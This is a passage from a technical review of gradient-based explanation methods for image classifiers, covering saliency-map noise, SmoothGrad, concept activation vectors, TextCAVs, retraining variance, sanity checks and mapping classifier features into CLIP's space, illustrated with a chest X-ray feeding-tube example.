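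Their method, RectGrad, keeps the gradient at a unit only if the unit's output times its gradient exceeds a threshold. They compared it with other methods by replacing the pixels each method ranked highest with a constant, training new networks on the altered images, and measuring how far accuracy fell. On their summary measure, where lower is better, removing random pixels scored 0.556, the raw gradient 0.557, SmoothGrad 0.554 and RectGrad 0.539. So the raw gradient was no better than chance at finding useful pixels, and SmoothGrad was barely better despite its cleaner maps. But the new networks may rely on different pixels from the original network, so the test is better evidence of which pixels carry information than of which ones the original network used.

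### Fluctuation as a real property of the network

The sine term in $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ is part of the function, so a faithful account of the function would include it. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue similarly that the apparent noise in saliency maps reflects the network's reliance on fine detail.

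Their argument treats a function as a sum of waves, with a power spectrum that gives the strength of each. Taking the derivative multiplies the height of a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $\omega$, so a wave of height 0.01 and frequency 1,000 produces a swing of 10 in the slope. A gradient therefore amplifies any high-frequency waves in a network.

The theorem relates the network's spectrum, which describes how sharply its output changes as pixel values change, to the saliency map's spectrum, which describes how grainy the map looks from one pixel to the next. For data such as photographs, where neighbouring pixels have similar values, the high-frequency ends of the two spectra are proportional. A grainy map would then indicate a network whose output changes sharply.

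To test this, the researchers trained networks that differed only in how sharply their activation units bend. They replaced the ReLU with

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta x}\big)$$

which is a rounded version of it and approaches the true ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Over four data settings, with ten training runs each, sharper units gave grainier maps on average.

If graininess is real, smoothing it away makes an explanation less faithful. Mehrpanah and colleagues treat SmoothGrad as the exact gradient of a different, smoother model $\tilde f$, and define the explanation gap as the total squared difference between the two gradients:

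$$\mathcal G = \int \lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x) \rVert^2\, dx$$

The smoother model is rarely available in explicit form, so in practice they measure the average frequency of each map and use the change in that average as a stand-in for the gap. Their results for a small convolutional network, in relative units, were:

| Network | Explanation | Average frequency | Change from raw gradient |
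|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU | Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 |
| Standard ReLU | SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Rounded ReLU | Raw gradient | 0.202 | 0 |
| Rounded ReLU | SmoothGrad | 0.196 | 0.005 |

On the standard network, there is a trade-off between a map's simplicity and its faithfulness. On the rounded network, the raw gradient is already simpler than SmoothGrad's map of the standard network. The trade-off was much milder for a standard ResNet-50, where SmoothGrad lowered the average frequency only from 0.263 to 0.247.

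The stand-in is crude because two maps can have the same average frequency and highlight entirely different pixels. The definition also sets the gap for the raw gradient to zero, so the framework assumes that the raw gradient is faithful and cannot be used to show it. According to the proof sketch, the high-frequency end of the spectrum depends on whether sharp transitions exist, not on how many there are, and a network could have a few that hardly ever affect a prediction.

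So the theorem doesn't settle the choice that Smilkov and colleagues posed. On the wiggly line, a slope of 11 at some point correctly describes a step of 0.0001, and a slope of 1 correctly describes a step of 0.1. A radiologist who asks whether a model relies on feeding tubes is asking about something like the larger step, because a tube changes an X-ray a lot. For that question, it is reasonable to call the fast swings noise, even though they are really in the model.

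The other way to get a clean map is to change the model. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training pictures also sharpened the maps. Adversarial training has a stronger effect. It trains a network on pictures that an algorithm has altered slightly to cause mistakes, and the resulting saliency maps are sparse, with most entries near zero. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, explain this for networks with two layers. They prove that a close relative of adversarial training, in the limit of many examples and small alterations, picks from among the most accurate classifiers one that minimizes

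$$\int \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_1\, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries, $\mu$ is the distribution of the data and $[f]$ measures the network's complexity. Penalties on absolute values tend to push small entries to zero. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes a growing literature that likewise looks for the cause of noisy maps in the trained model and not only in the explanation method. None of this helps a hospital that wants to understand a model it already has, since retraining produces a different model with a different gradient.

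### What a gradient implies about predictions

The fluctuations limit what anyone can conclude from a gradient, whether or not we call them noise. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) defines when an explanation is informative for a user who already knows what kind of function a model is, say a linear one, and its output for one input. An explanation for that input is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that was possible before the user received it.

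A linear function is fully determined by its gradient and one output. But if a function is only known to stay within some small distance $\varepsilon$ of a linear one, like a line with small wiggles, its gradient at one input gives no information about its predictions on any finite set of other inputs. The proof is that any such function can be altered in a tiny region around the input to have any required gradient there, without changing those predictions.

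Limiting how fast the gradient may change helps, because the gradient at an input must then stay roughly the same over some neighbourhood. A limit on the function's steepness doesn't help, because a steep wiggle can be replaced by a gentler one in a smaller region. Knowing that the gradient is stable around the particular input is also enough. A low VarGrad value is evidence of this stability, though a finite number of noisy samples can't prove it.

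These are worst-case results about whole classes of functions. Training doesn't pick an arbitrary function from the class, and an analyst who has the model can run it on more inputs. But the results explain why a gradient alone is weak evidence about a deep network's behaviour.

### Directions the data never take

Linearity does not remove all the ambiguity. Günther and colleagues assume that inputs can vary in every direction, but features inside a network may vary in only some.

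We can picture the features of every X-ray as points on a sheet of paper, and the logit as the height of a flat board above the sheet. If the points are spread over the paper, the board's heights above them determine how it tilts. If the points all lie on one straight line, the heights determine only the board's slope along that line. Its slope across the line can be anything, because rotating the board around the line doesn't change its height above any of the points.

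For example, suppose all features have the form $(t, t)$. Models with weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all give the logit $2t$, so they make identical predictions on every X-ray. The concept vector $(0, 1)$ has a sensitivity score of 1 in the first model, 0 in the second and −3 in the third. The concept vector $(1, 1)$, which points along the line that the features lie on, has a score of 2 in all three.

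Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove the general version while studying features of language models. Let $F$ be the model's output as a function of its features, $x_1$ one observed feature vector, and $\zeta$ any vector perpendicular to all differences between observed feature vectors. Then

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta\cdot(x - x_1)$$

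agrees with $F$ on all the data, because the added term is zero there. Its gradient differs by $\zeta$, and the sensitivity along a direction $v$ differs by $\zeta\cdot v$. If $v$ has any component outside the directions of the data, one can choose $\zeta$ to make its sensitivity any number at all, including one of the opposite sign.

The noise in the wiggly line came from the slope changing too fast. Here the slope is constant, so making the model smoother doesn't help. Guo and colleagues note that their result holds even when the gradient's rate of change is limited. *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* (Srinivas) recommends training models to be smooth so that models with matching predictions also have similar gradients, but this result limits where that advice applies. A penalty on the size of the weights would work better in this case, because the shortest weight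 vector that gives the logit $2t$ is (1, 1), which has no component across the line.

The covered corner in the CIFAR-10 experiment may be a pixel-level example of this. For their measurements, Kim, Seo and colleagues used the same random patch in every image. Because the training data never varied in that corner, training did not push the network to become insensitive to it. The network applies the same filters everywhere in a picture, so filters it learned elsewhere would also have responded to the patch.

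An off-data component still describes how the model behaves. If someone manually moved the features across the line, the logit would change exactly as the gradient indicates. The component counts as noise only because $n$ is defined in terms of realistic inputs.

### The last feature layer

At the last feature layer, where the TextCAVs gradient is the fixed row of weights $w_k$, most of the accounts above have nothing to explain:

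- With no layers between the features and the output, the correlation that Balduzzi and colleagues derived is $1/2^0 = 1$, so nothing shatters.
- SmoothGrad returns the average of identical rows, which is $w_k$. The formula from Agarwal and colleagues gives the same result, since $\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{cov}(a, w_k\cdot a + b_k) = \Sigma^{-1}\Sigma w_k = w_k$.
- VarGrad is zero, because a linear function has no higher derivatives.

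Averaging the gradient over many X-rays instead of noisy copies of one also leaves it unchanged. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* describes NoiseGrad, a variant that adds noise to a model's weights instead of its inputs. If the noise added to $w_k$ averages to zero, the mean gradient is still $w_k$.

A grainy saliency map of an X-ray is therefore not evidence of noise in a TextCAVs ranking. The earlier layers may respond erratically to pixels, but this affects the direction in which a real tube shifts the features, not the gradient at the last layer. The gradient would be noisy if an analyst followed Nicolson's advice and tried earlier layers, because it would then pass back through ReLUs. Another form of noise could appear if the analyst explained the probability of a class instead of its logit. With softmax, which is the usual way to convert the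 logits of competing classes into probabilities, the gradient of a probability depends on all the other probabilities and so differs between images.

What can still go wrong at the last layer is the row of weights itself. For the usual classification losses, a basic training step on one picture changes the row by

$$\Delta w_k = -\eta\,(p_k - y_k)\,a$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $p_k$ the predicted probability and $y_k$ the correct label, 0 or 1. Every change is a multiple of some picture's feature vector. In a direction perpendicular to all of them, the row never changes and keeps its random starting value.

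Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, but this can be slow. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay setting of 0.0001, a weight loses a hundred-thousandth of its value per step, so 37% of it is left after 100,000 steps. A model can also use a direction early in training and stop using it later as the earlier layers change, which leaves a learned weight behind. These leftover weights don't affect predictions but can still raise a sentence's score, like the weight of 0.8 in the earlier three-axis example.

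With softmax, the part of the row that all classes share also has no effect on predictions. Adding the same vector to every class's row changes all logits equally and leaves every probability unchanged, but it can reorder the concepts for each class. Training steps on the classification loss never change the average row, because the softmax terms $p_k - y_k$ add up to zero, so the shared part is left over from the random initialization. On ImageNet it should be small, since the average of 1,000 random rows is about a thirtieth the size of one row. Subtracting the average row removes it. A model that decides on each label separately doesn't have this problem.

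It is unlikely that the data leave many directions completely unused. A large collection of X-rays has many more pictures than ResNet-50's last layer has features. Apart from features that are zero for every X-ray, the data probably vary at least slightly in most directions. But slight variation leaves the weights poorly determined. In ordinary linear regression, the random error of a weight along some direction is proportional to

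$$\frac{1}{s\sqrt N}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the data in that direction and $N$ the number of examples. If the features vary a hundred times less along one axis than along another, the weight on it has a hundred times the error. A classifier with weight decay won't follow this formula exactly, but the tendency should be similar. Variation from training, which one can measure by training the network again, should therefore be largest in the directions that the data hardly use.

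Whether this affects the ranking depends on the concept vectors. Suppose features vary with a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.01 along another, and the row is (1, 5). The second axis then accounts for about 0.25% of the variance of the logit across real pictures. A sentence with the vector (0.5, 0.5) gets a score of 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, five sixths of which comes from the second axis. The second axis contributes nothing to the score of a sentence with the vector (0.5, 0).

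An analyst could remove such directions by projecting onto the ones that the data do use. With $P$ for this projection,

$$(P w_k)\cdot v_c = w_k\cdot(P v_c)$$

so cleaning the gradient and cleaning the concept vector give the same score, and the analyst doesn't have to decide which of the two is at fault.

The cut-off is hard to choose because a rare feature can also produce little variance. If one X-ray in a thousand shows an unusual device that shifts the features by 1 along its own axis, the standard deviation along that axis is only about 0.03. A cut-off that removes poorly determined weights could then also remove the device's axis, and with it the evidence that the model relies on the device. Before discarding a direction, an analyst would have to look at the X-rays that lie furthest along it.

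## Repeating an explanation with one part changed

Leftover weights come from one training run, so retraining the classifier should change them. Analysts can test the other parts of the calculation the same way. Even without knowing the right answer, they can change one part, repeat the explanation, and see whether the feeding tube stays at the top of the atelectasis list.

| Part changed | Likely reason if the tube's rank moves |
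|---|---|
| X-rays at which the software takes the gradient | Gradient noise from the layers above |
| Images or random starting values used to fit the mapping $h$ | Mapping error |
| Vision-language model | Mapping error, including errors common to every fit with the old model |
| Wording of the sentence | A text embedding that depends on phrasing as well as meaning |
| Training run of the target model | Gradient noise, or a model that uses different features |

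Changing the X-rays doesn't change a TextCAVs explanation, because the gradient at the last feature layer is the same for every image. Retraining the target model always changes the mapping too, because the new model has a new feature space. The retrained model's scores are also on a different scale, so an analyst should compare the sentences' ranks, or how many standard deviations each sentence's score is above the average for its list.

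Nobody seems to have published this full comparison for concept vectors made from text. The experiments on single parts mostly concern saliency maps and concept vectors made from images.

### Training the target model again

In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ten ImageNet classes. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the random order of the training pictures, and all reached an accuracy between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each test picture, the researchers computed 30 saliency maps and a signal-to-noise ratio,

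$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the average map and $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each pixel across the networks. The mean ratio for the raw gradient was 0.59, so the variation between networks was about 70% larger than what they had in common. Over three architectures and two datasets, the ratio ranged from 0.44 to 0.59. The researchers also picked single networks whose maps varied a lot, and for one picture of a golf ball, these networks highlighted areas that hardly overlapped with the average map.

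SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, reached only 0.68 on the same ten classes. Its maps look much cleaner, but they depend on the training run almost as much.

Averaging over networks works better. The noise in an average of $n$ independent maps falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so averaging over 30 networks raises the ratio 5.5-fold and over 50 networks 7-fold. Woerl and colleagues regard values well above 1 as acceptable. If a single network has a ratio of 0.59, reaching 3 would take about 26 networks, and if it has 0.44, about 47. Ratios measured this way are slightly too high, because the average of 30 maps of pure noise isn't exactly zero and would give a ratio of about 0.18. This hardly affects the result for gradients, but it matters for SHAP, a popular method for dividing a prediction among pixels, because its ratios were only between 0.25 and 0.42.

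The researchers also changed one part at a time. Giving every network the same starting weights raised the ratio from 0.694 to 0.830. If the common signal was equally strong in both cases, this removed only about 30% of the variance, and the rest would come from the random choices during training.

The result most relevant to TextCAVs is probably GradCAM's at the last convolutional layer. GradCAM weights each feature's map of the picture by the average gradient for that feature and adds up the results. In a ResNet, those gradients are the class weights $w_k$ up to a constant, so GradCAM uses the same row of weights as TextCAVs. Its ratio was 2.4 for ResNet-18 and 3.2 for the much deeper ResNet-101, far better than for pixel gradients. This is encouraging for TextCAVs, but a GradCAM map depends on $w_k$ only through the features of a real picture. A leftover weight in a direction absent from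 every picture's features doesn't affect the map but can still raise a sentence's TextCAVs score.

In *On the Generalization of Gradient-Based Neural Network Interpretations*, Choi and Farnia changed the training data as well. They split a training set into 2, 4, 8 or 16 parts that share no pictures, trained a network on each part, and compared the networks on test pictures. As the parts got smaller, agreement between saliency maps fell faster than agreement between predictions. They also altered pictures using one network's gradients and measured how much this disturbed another network's saliency maps. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between a ResNet's maps before and after the change was 0.37 for networks trained on half the data and 0.28 for those trained on a sixteenth. On a harder collection with 200 classes, the correlation fell from 0.12 to 0.03.

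They conclude that a reliable gradient explanation needs more training data than an accurate classifier. Their theory supports this only weakly. Its upper limit on how much worse saliency maps can get between training and test pictures is larger than the known limit for classification errors, but a higher limit doesn't prove a higher error. The experiments are better evidence, and they matter for medical models, where rare conditions may have few examples.

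The problem also occurs with text. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compared pairs of text classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and agreed on the vast majority of predictions. The words that the explanations ranked highest could overlap as little between these two classifiers as between a trained classifier and an untrained one.

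### Redrawing the pictures behind a concept vector

TCAV scores can vary between runs even when the model is not retrained, because the analyst compares the concept pictures with randomly chosen ones. Wenkmann and Garreau give the example of an analyst who gets a score of 0.7 in one run, meaning the concept favours the class, and 0.5 in the next, meaning it has no consistent effect.

To measure this, Wenkmann and Garreau drew between 10 and 300 random examples, computed 50 concept vectors for each number, and repeated the procedure ten times. With $N$ random examples, the variance of the vector and of a single picture's sensitivity score both fell roughly as $1/N$. The variance of the TCAV score, which counts only the signs of the sensitivity scores, often stopped falling. Averaging the TCAV scores of $s$ separate runs lowers the variance as $1/s$, so they recommend many runs with a moderate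 number of random examples each. For a stable vector, they recommend one run with as many random examples as possible, computing the vector as the difference between the two groups' average features.

The $1/N$ rule fits some ways of computing the vector better than others. The original TCAV software by default trains a linear classifier with what is called a hinge loss. For this classifier, at one middle layer of ResNet-50, the fitted variance was

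$$\frac{3.01}{N} + 0.49$$

Going from 100 random pictures to 300 lowers the variance only from 0.52 to 0.50. The constant term in the variance curve probably comes from randomness in the classifier's training, which adding pictures doesn't remove. For the difference of averages, the curve was $7.24/N + 0.01$, and the same increase in pictures cuts the variance by more than half.

The significance test that Kim and colleagues built into TCAV also relies on repetition. It compares the scores from typically 500 runs with 0.5. The test filtered out some misleading results, such as the high score that "dotted" had for "zebra" at one layer of an image network.

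The test is fairly easy to pass, though. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 is over four standard errors from 0.5 and is statistically significant, even though the effect is tiny. The value 0.5 may also be the wrong comparison, since random concept vectors need not average exactly 0.5 at every layer. Nicolson avoids that assumption by plotting the average score of random concept vectors at each layer next to the scores of real concepts. Because all 500 runs use the same concept pictures, any peculiarity of those pictures affects every run.

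The pool of comparison pictures can cause the same problem. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derive the mean and covariance of a concept vector computed as a difference of averages:

$$\mathbb E[v] = \mu_c - \mu_r, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_c}{n_c} + \frac{\Sigma_r}{n_r}$$

Here $\mu$, $\Sigma$ and $n$ are the mean features, their covariance and the number of pictures, with $c$ for the concept pictures and $r$ for the comparison pictures. Drawing more pictures from the same pool shrinks the concept vector's covariance but doesn't change $\mu_r$. Using a different pool, such as X-rays from outpatients instead of intensive care patients, shifts $\mu_r$ and therefore the vector, however many pictures the analyst uses. To show how much this choice can matter, they construct an attack that changes the concept vector so that the sensitivity scores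 of chosen classes have chosen signs.

TextCAVs does not use comparison pictures, but the images used to fit $h$ serve a similar purpose. An analyst can draw a new random sample of these images, fit $h$ again and compare the rankings. Refitting takes little compute because $h$ and $g$ are only two linear layers.

### Replacing learned weights with random ones

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* made a much larger change, destroying what the model had learned. It replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image network, with random ones in 17 steps from the output down to the input. A method that explains what the network has learned should give a different map afterwards. The raw gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through each ReLU, gave practically the same map for the trained and randomized networks.

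In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a viewer could easily mistake this highlighting for a sensible explanation.

Some results depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path and multiply it by the change in the input. This multiplication kept the outline of a bird visible after several steps of randomization, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. But the signs became arbitrary, and the correlation that included them fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

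Failing this check is a good reason to distrust a method, but passing it is weak evidence in its favour. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that maps of pure noise get nearly the best possible result. One of the measures in the original check, the structural similarity of two maps $A$ and $B$, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

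where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of zero, so this factor is close to zero and the explanation appears to have changed completely. A noisy gradient therefore does well partly because it is noisy.

Binder and colleagues also point out that replacing weights can leave much of a network's behaviour intact. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry signals around a randomized layer, and the logits before and after randomizing one layer were clearly correlated, so a faithful explanation should also stay similar. In their test, which blurred the parts of a picture that each method ranked highest, guided backpropagation predicted the network's response better than the raw gradient did, although it fails the 2018 check.

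*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the raw gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted that object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so the check did not favor either method on that task. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) applies similar checks to the measures that researchers use to grade descriptions of single neurons, and finds that no human study so far has used a measure that passes.

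There is less evidence for concepts. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a weight randomization test of CRAFT, a method that finds recurring patterns in a network's features and treats them as concepts. The concepts from the randomized network were drastically different and mostly reflected the distribution of colours in the picture.

TextCAVs would almost certainly pass, because random class weights $w_k$ give an unrelated ranking. The check can still be useful for single sentences. If the entries of $w_k$ are drawn independently from a bell curve, a sentence's scores over many draws also follow a bell curve, with a spread proportional to the length of the sentence's vector. A sentence whose vector is twice as long as the others would land in the top 1% for about 12% of random draws. If the tube sentence ranked that high as often, its vector's length would partly explain its place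 at the top of the atelectasis list.

### Changing several parts at once

Changing one part at a time shows that part's effect only when the others are set as they were. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind with neural networks trained on data from online courses. For each course, the researchers trained five networks with different random seeds, then explained the best one five times with different seeds for the explanation method. Importance scores varied a lot between networks and much less between repeated explanations. In two of the courses, the repeated explanations gave almost the same scores. But the researchers repeated the explanation only for the best network, so the result might be different for the other four.

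A crossed design gives a score for every combination. For the X-ray model, this could mean five retrained classifiers, five mapping fits for each, and three wordings of the tube sentence, such as "Nasogastric tube in place", "There is a feeding tube" and "Enteric tube noted". That gives 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 scores. Retraining the five classifiers takes most of the compute, since the rest is only 25 linear fits and 75 dot products.

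The following numbers are invented to show the calculation. Scores are in standard deviations above the average score of the sentences on the same list. The five classifiers have average scores of 2.9, 2.4, 2.0, 1.6 and 1.1, and the three wordings have averages of 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5. When each fit's scores are averaged over the wordings, the variance among the five fits for one classifier is typically 0.09. The variance left after subtracting the effects of classifier, fit and wording is 0.11.

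The averages of the classifiers have a variance of 0.485, but a small part of this comes from the fits and the leftover variation, which five fits and 15 scores don't average out completely. Each of the other variances needs a similar correction:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{fit:}\quad & 0.09 - 0.11/3 \approx 0.053\\
\text{classifier:}\quad & 0.485 - 0.053/5 - 0.11/15 \approx 0.467\\
\text{wording:}\quad & 0.25 - 0.11/25 \approx 0.246
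\end{aligned}
$$

| Source of variation | Variance (invented) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of the classifier | 0.467 | 53% |
| Mapping fit | 0.053 | 6% |
| Wording | 0.246 | 28% |
| Left over | 0.110 | 13% |

With these numbers, averaging over several wordings would make the score quite a bit more stable, while fitting the mapping more carefully would hardly help. The leftover variation comes from particular combinations of classifier, mapping and wording, such as a wording that scores high with only one of the mappings. It isn't measurement error, because the same combination always gives the same score.

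It is important to compare fits within each classifier. If the same five image samples were used for every classifier and the fits to each sample were averaged over all five classifiers, the averages might be nearly equal even if the fits are unstable, because errors in five unrelated feature spaces tend to cancel.

Five classifiers are also very few for estimating a variance. If their average scores follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval for the variance runs from about 0.4 to 8 times the measured value. With three wordings, it runs from about 0.3 to 40 times. The shares suggest that the classifier matters more than the mapping fit, but the difference between 53% and 28% means very little. Testing more wordings would take almost no extra work, so there is no good reason to stop at three.

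### Retrained models may use different features

If most of the variation comes from retraining, the classifiers may have learned to rely on different features, even if they have the same accuracy. For example, one may use feeding tubes to predict atelectasis, while another uses the raised diaphragm. Their rankings should then differ, so the variation need not be gradient noise. A method that gave both classifiers the same ranking would be wrong about at least one of them.

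*Agree to Disagree* (2021) argues that this is usually the case. The researchers varied the random seed, the order of the training data and the dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random), and found that the explanations changed. Because this happened both with gradient methods and with methods that alter the input, they attribute the changes to the models and not to the explanation methods. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, didn't have this problem. Woerl and colleagues likewise suspect that some of the variation in their maps comes from networks focusing on different parts of an object.

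That reading is reasonable, but it can't explain every possible difference between gradients. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that for any two-class classifier, one can construct another that gives every input the same label but has arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. The proof doesn't show that training produces such pairs of models.

It helps to remove the more obvious differences first. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026), the researchers trained 200 copies of a text classifier with different seeds, kept a group whose accuracies didn't differ significantly, and compared explanations only on texts that every model in the group labelled the same way. Their explanation method is deterministic, so it adds no randomness. The remaining variation can't come from different labels, but it could still come from models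 reaching the same label for different reasons.

For the X-ray models, an analyst could compare each classifier's atelectasis logits on X-rays with tubes and similar X-rays without them. If only the classifiers with a high tube score give clearly higher logits to the X-rays with tubes, much of the variation in scores is real. If the difference in logits is similar across classifiers, noise or mapping error is more likely.

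The right response also depends on what the analyst wants to know. Woerl and colleagues average over networks because they want to learn about the data, such as which features of a tissue sample go with a disease, so anything specific to one network is a nuisance to them. A hospital, however, wants to know about the one model it has installed. If three out of five retrained models have a tube sensitivity of 1 and two have 0, the average is 0.6, which is not the sensitivity of any of the five.

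### Errors that every repetition shares

A ranking that never moves can also be wrong. Split the mapping error for the tube sentence into a part $\bar e$ that every fit shares and a part $r_f$ specific to fit $f$. With $G$ for the computed gradient and $v$ for the true direction of the concept, the score is

$$S_f = G\cdot v + G\cdot \bar e + G\cdot r_f$$

Only the last term varies between fits, so it accounts for all the variance, and averaging over fits reduces only that term. Suppose the correct score is 0.1, the shared error adds 0.7, and the fits vary by at most 0.05 either way. Every score then lies between 0.75 and 0.85, so the result looks precise even though it is about eight times the correct score.

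Some of the agreement in the retraining experiments may be of this kind. When Choi and Farnia started their networks from weights already trained on ImageNet, pairs of networks produced almost identical GradCAM maps. They attribute this to the larger amount of training data, but both networks in a pair also started from the same weights, so they would share any peculiarity of those weights. Their theory also predicts that stronger smoothing makes SmoothGrad maps more consistent but pushes them towards a constant map, which would be identical across networks and give no information about any of them.

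The way to expose a shared error is to change its cause. Refitting $h$ can't reveal a mistake in the text embedding, because every fit starts from the same embedding. Switching to another vision-language model might, but two medical models may both have been trained on captions that mention feeding tubes and collapsed lungs together. Both could then place the sentence about tubes too close to collapsed lungs, and that sentence would stay at the top of the list after the switch.

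## How well features carry over from one model to another

If every repetition shares the same mapping error, an analyst has to find it by checking what the mapping does to concepts in images whose content is known. Which errors to check for depends on the loss used to train the mapping, because every loss fails to penalize some errors.

### Ways to connect two feature spaces

The simplest approach moves the pictures and leaves the text where it is. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, ran ImageNet photographs through a classifier and through CLIP, and fitted the matrix $W$ and offset $b$ that minimize

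$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \lVert W a(x) + b - u(x)\rVert^2$$

where $a(x)$ and $u(x)$ are the two models' features for picture $x$. To find out whether a picture shows "red food", they map its features into CLIP's space and measure the angle to the text embedding. They kept the map linear because a more flexible function could change the meaning of the features. About a fifth of ImageNet's training pictures was enough to fit it.

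This loss constrains only the average error over pictures, and text plays no part in it.

In *Text2Concept*, a short workshop version of the same work, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues also tried mapping in the opposite direction, from CLIP to the classifier, as TextCAVs does. They found this less effective, possibly because CLIP has fewer features than most classifiers. Their version of CLIP has 512 features and ResNet-50 has 2,048, so a linear map from CLIP to ResNet-50 can reach at most 512 of the 2,048 dimensions. If the classifier represents something in the remaining directions, no text can produce a concept vector for it, however well the map is trained.

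Shipard, Wiliem and colleagues (2024), in *Zoom-shot*, used three losses to train two maps together, $g$ from the image network to CLIP and $h$ from CLIP back. The reconstruction loss compares $g(a)$ with CLIP's features for the same picture. The cycle loss, which TextCAVs also uses, penalizes features that change when mapped to the other space and back. The distillation loss trains the maps to reproduce, in the image network's space, CLIP's similarities between pictures and 50 general prompts such as "a photo of a dog".

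The cycle loss alone can't determine where a text should go. Suppose that all round trips are perfect. Take any invertible matrix $R$ and replace $h$ by $Rh$ and $g$ by $gR^{-1}$. The round trip from CLIP is then

$$gR^{-1}Rh = gh$$

exactly as before, and the round trip from the classifier also stays perfect. But $R$ can send the text for "tube" to any nonzero vector at all. An experiment with MobileNetV3, a small image network, bears this out. Shipard and colleagues mapped its picture features into CLIP's space and classified them by the nearest class name, with these average accuracies over nine datasets:

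| Training losses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cycle | 2.0% |
| Distillation | 6.3% |
| Reconstruction | 23.9% |
| Reconstruction and cycle | 28.4% |
| All three | 29.1% |

The cycle loss is nearly useless alone but helps once the reconstruction loss has determined where pictures are mapped. But these accuracies test $g$, not $h$, which produces the concept vectors in TextCAVs. The distillation loss may matter more for $h$, because it is the only one of the three that compares mapped text with pictures in the classifier's space.

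Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, do without a map. For each concept $c$, they compute CLIP's similarity between the text and each of 1,000 probe images. They then train a vector $v_c$ in the classifier's space to have the same similarities to the same images, by minimizing the average of

$$\big(\cos(v_c, a(x)) - \cos(t_c, u(x))\big)^2$$

where $t_c$ is the text embedding. This constrains one concept at a time, and only through its effect on the probe images. With 2,048 features, 1,000 images can't determine the whole vector, so part of it depends on the random starting point.

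A more immediate problem was that similarities in CLIP have a different average and spread from similarities in the classifier, so forcing them to be equal gave poor concept vectors. Huang and colleagues measured how often a vector correctly sorted test pictures into those with the concept and those without. On ResNet-50, ordinary concept vectors trained on ten pictures with the concept and ten without reached 71.3%, while the plain version of LG-CAV reached only 67.5%. Giving CLIP's similarities the classifier's average and spread raised LG-CAV's accuracy to 74.2%, and further refinements raised it to 76.5%. Text-To-Concept reached 72.4%. But LG-CAV also used the 20 labelled pictures in this experiment, so the result doesn't show how good a vector one can get from text alone.

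### Measuring the fit

The most direct measure is $R^2$, the share of the variance in the other model's features that the map predicts on new pictures. Moayeri and colleagues found values above 0.6 for many pairs of models. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports 0.786 for a map from ResNet-18 to CLIP.

A map between models can have a high $R^2$ and still make large errors on single concepts. If a device appears in 1% of X-rays and shifts the features by one overall standard deviation, it accounts for about 1% of the variance. A map that ignored the device might have an $R^2$ of 0.78 instead of 0.79.

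A low $R^2$ isn't always bad either. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* gives two examples to show that its map is not faithful. In one, CLIP correctly classified a picture as a plane, but ResNet-18 classified it as a ship. CLIP's classifier also predicted a ship when given the mapped ResNet-18 features. By the paper's definition, the map failed because it didn't reproduce CLIP's features. But this looks like a success for someone who wants to explain ResNet-18, because the map preserved that network's mistake. A map with an $R^2$ of 1 would have had to supply information that ResNet-18 may not have.

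Many researchers therefore test whether mapped features still support classification. In tests by Moayeri and colleagues, the best networks reached 85% accuracy on a task with 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores, even though they had been trained without labels. Most networks were barely better than chance on handwritten digits, but they did better than CLIP itself at naming colours.

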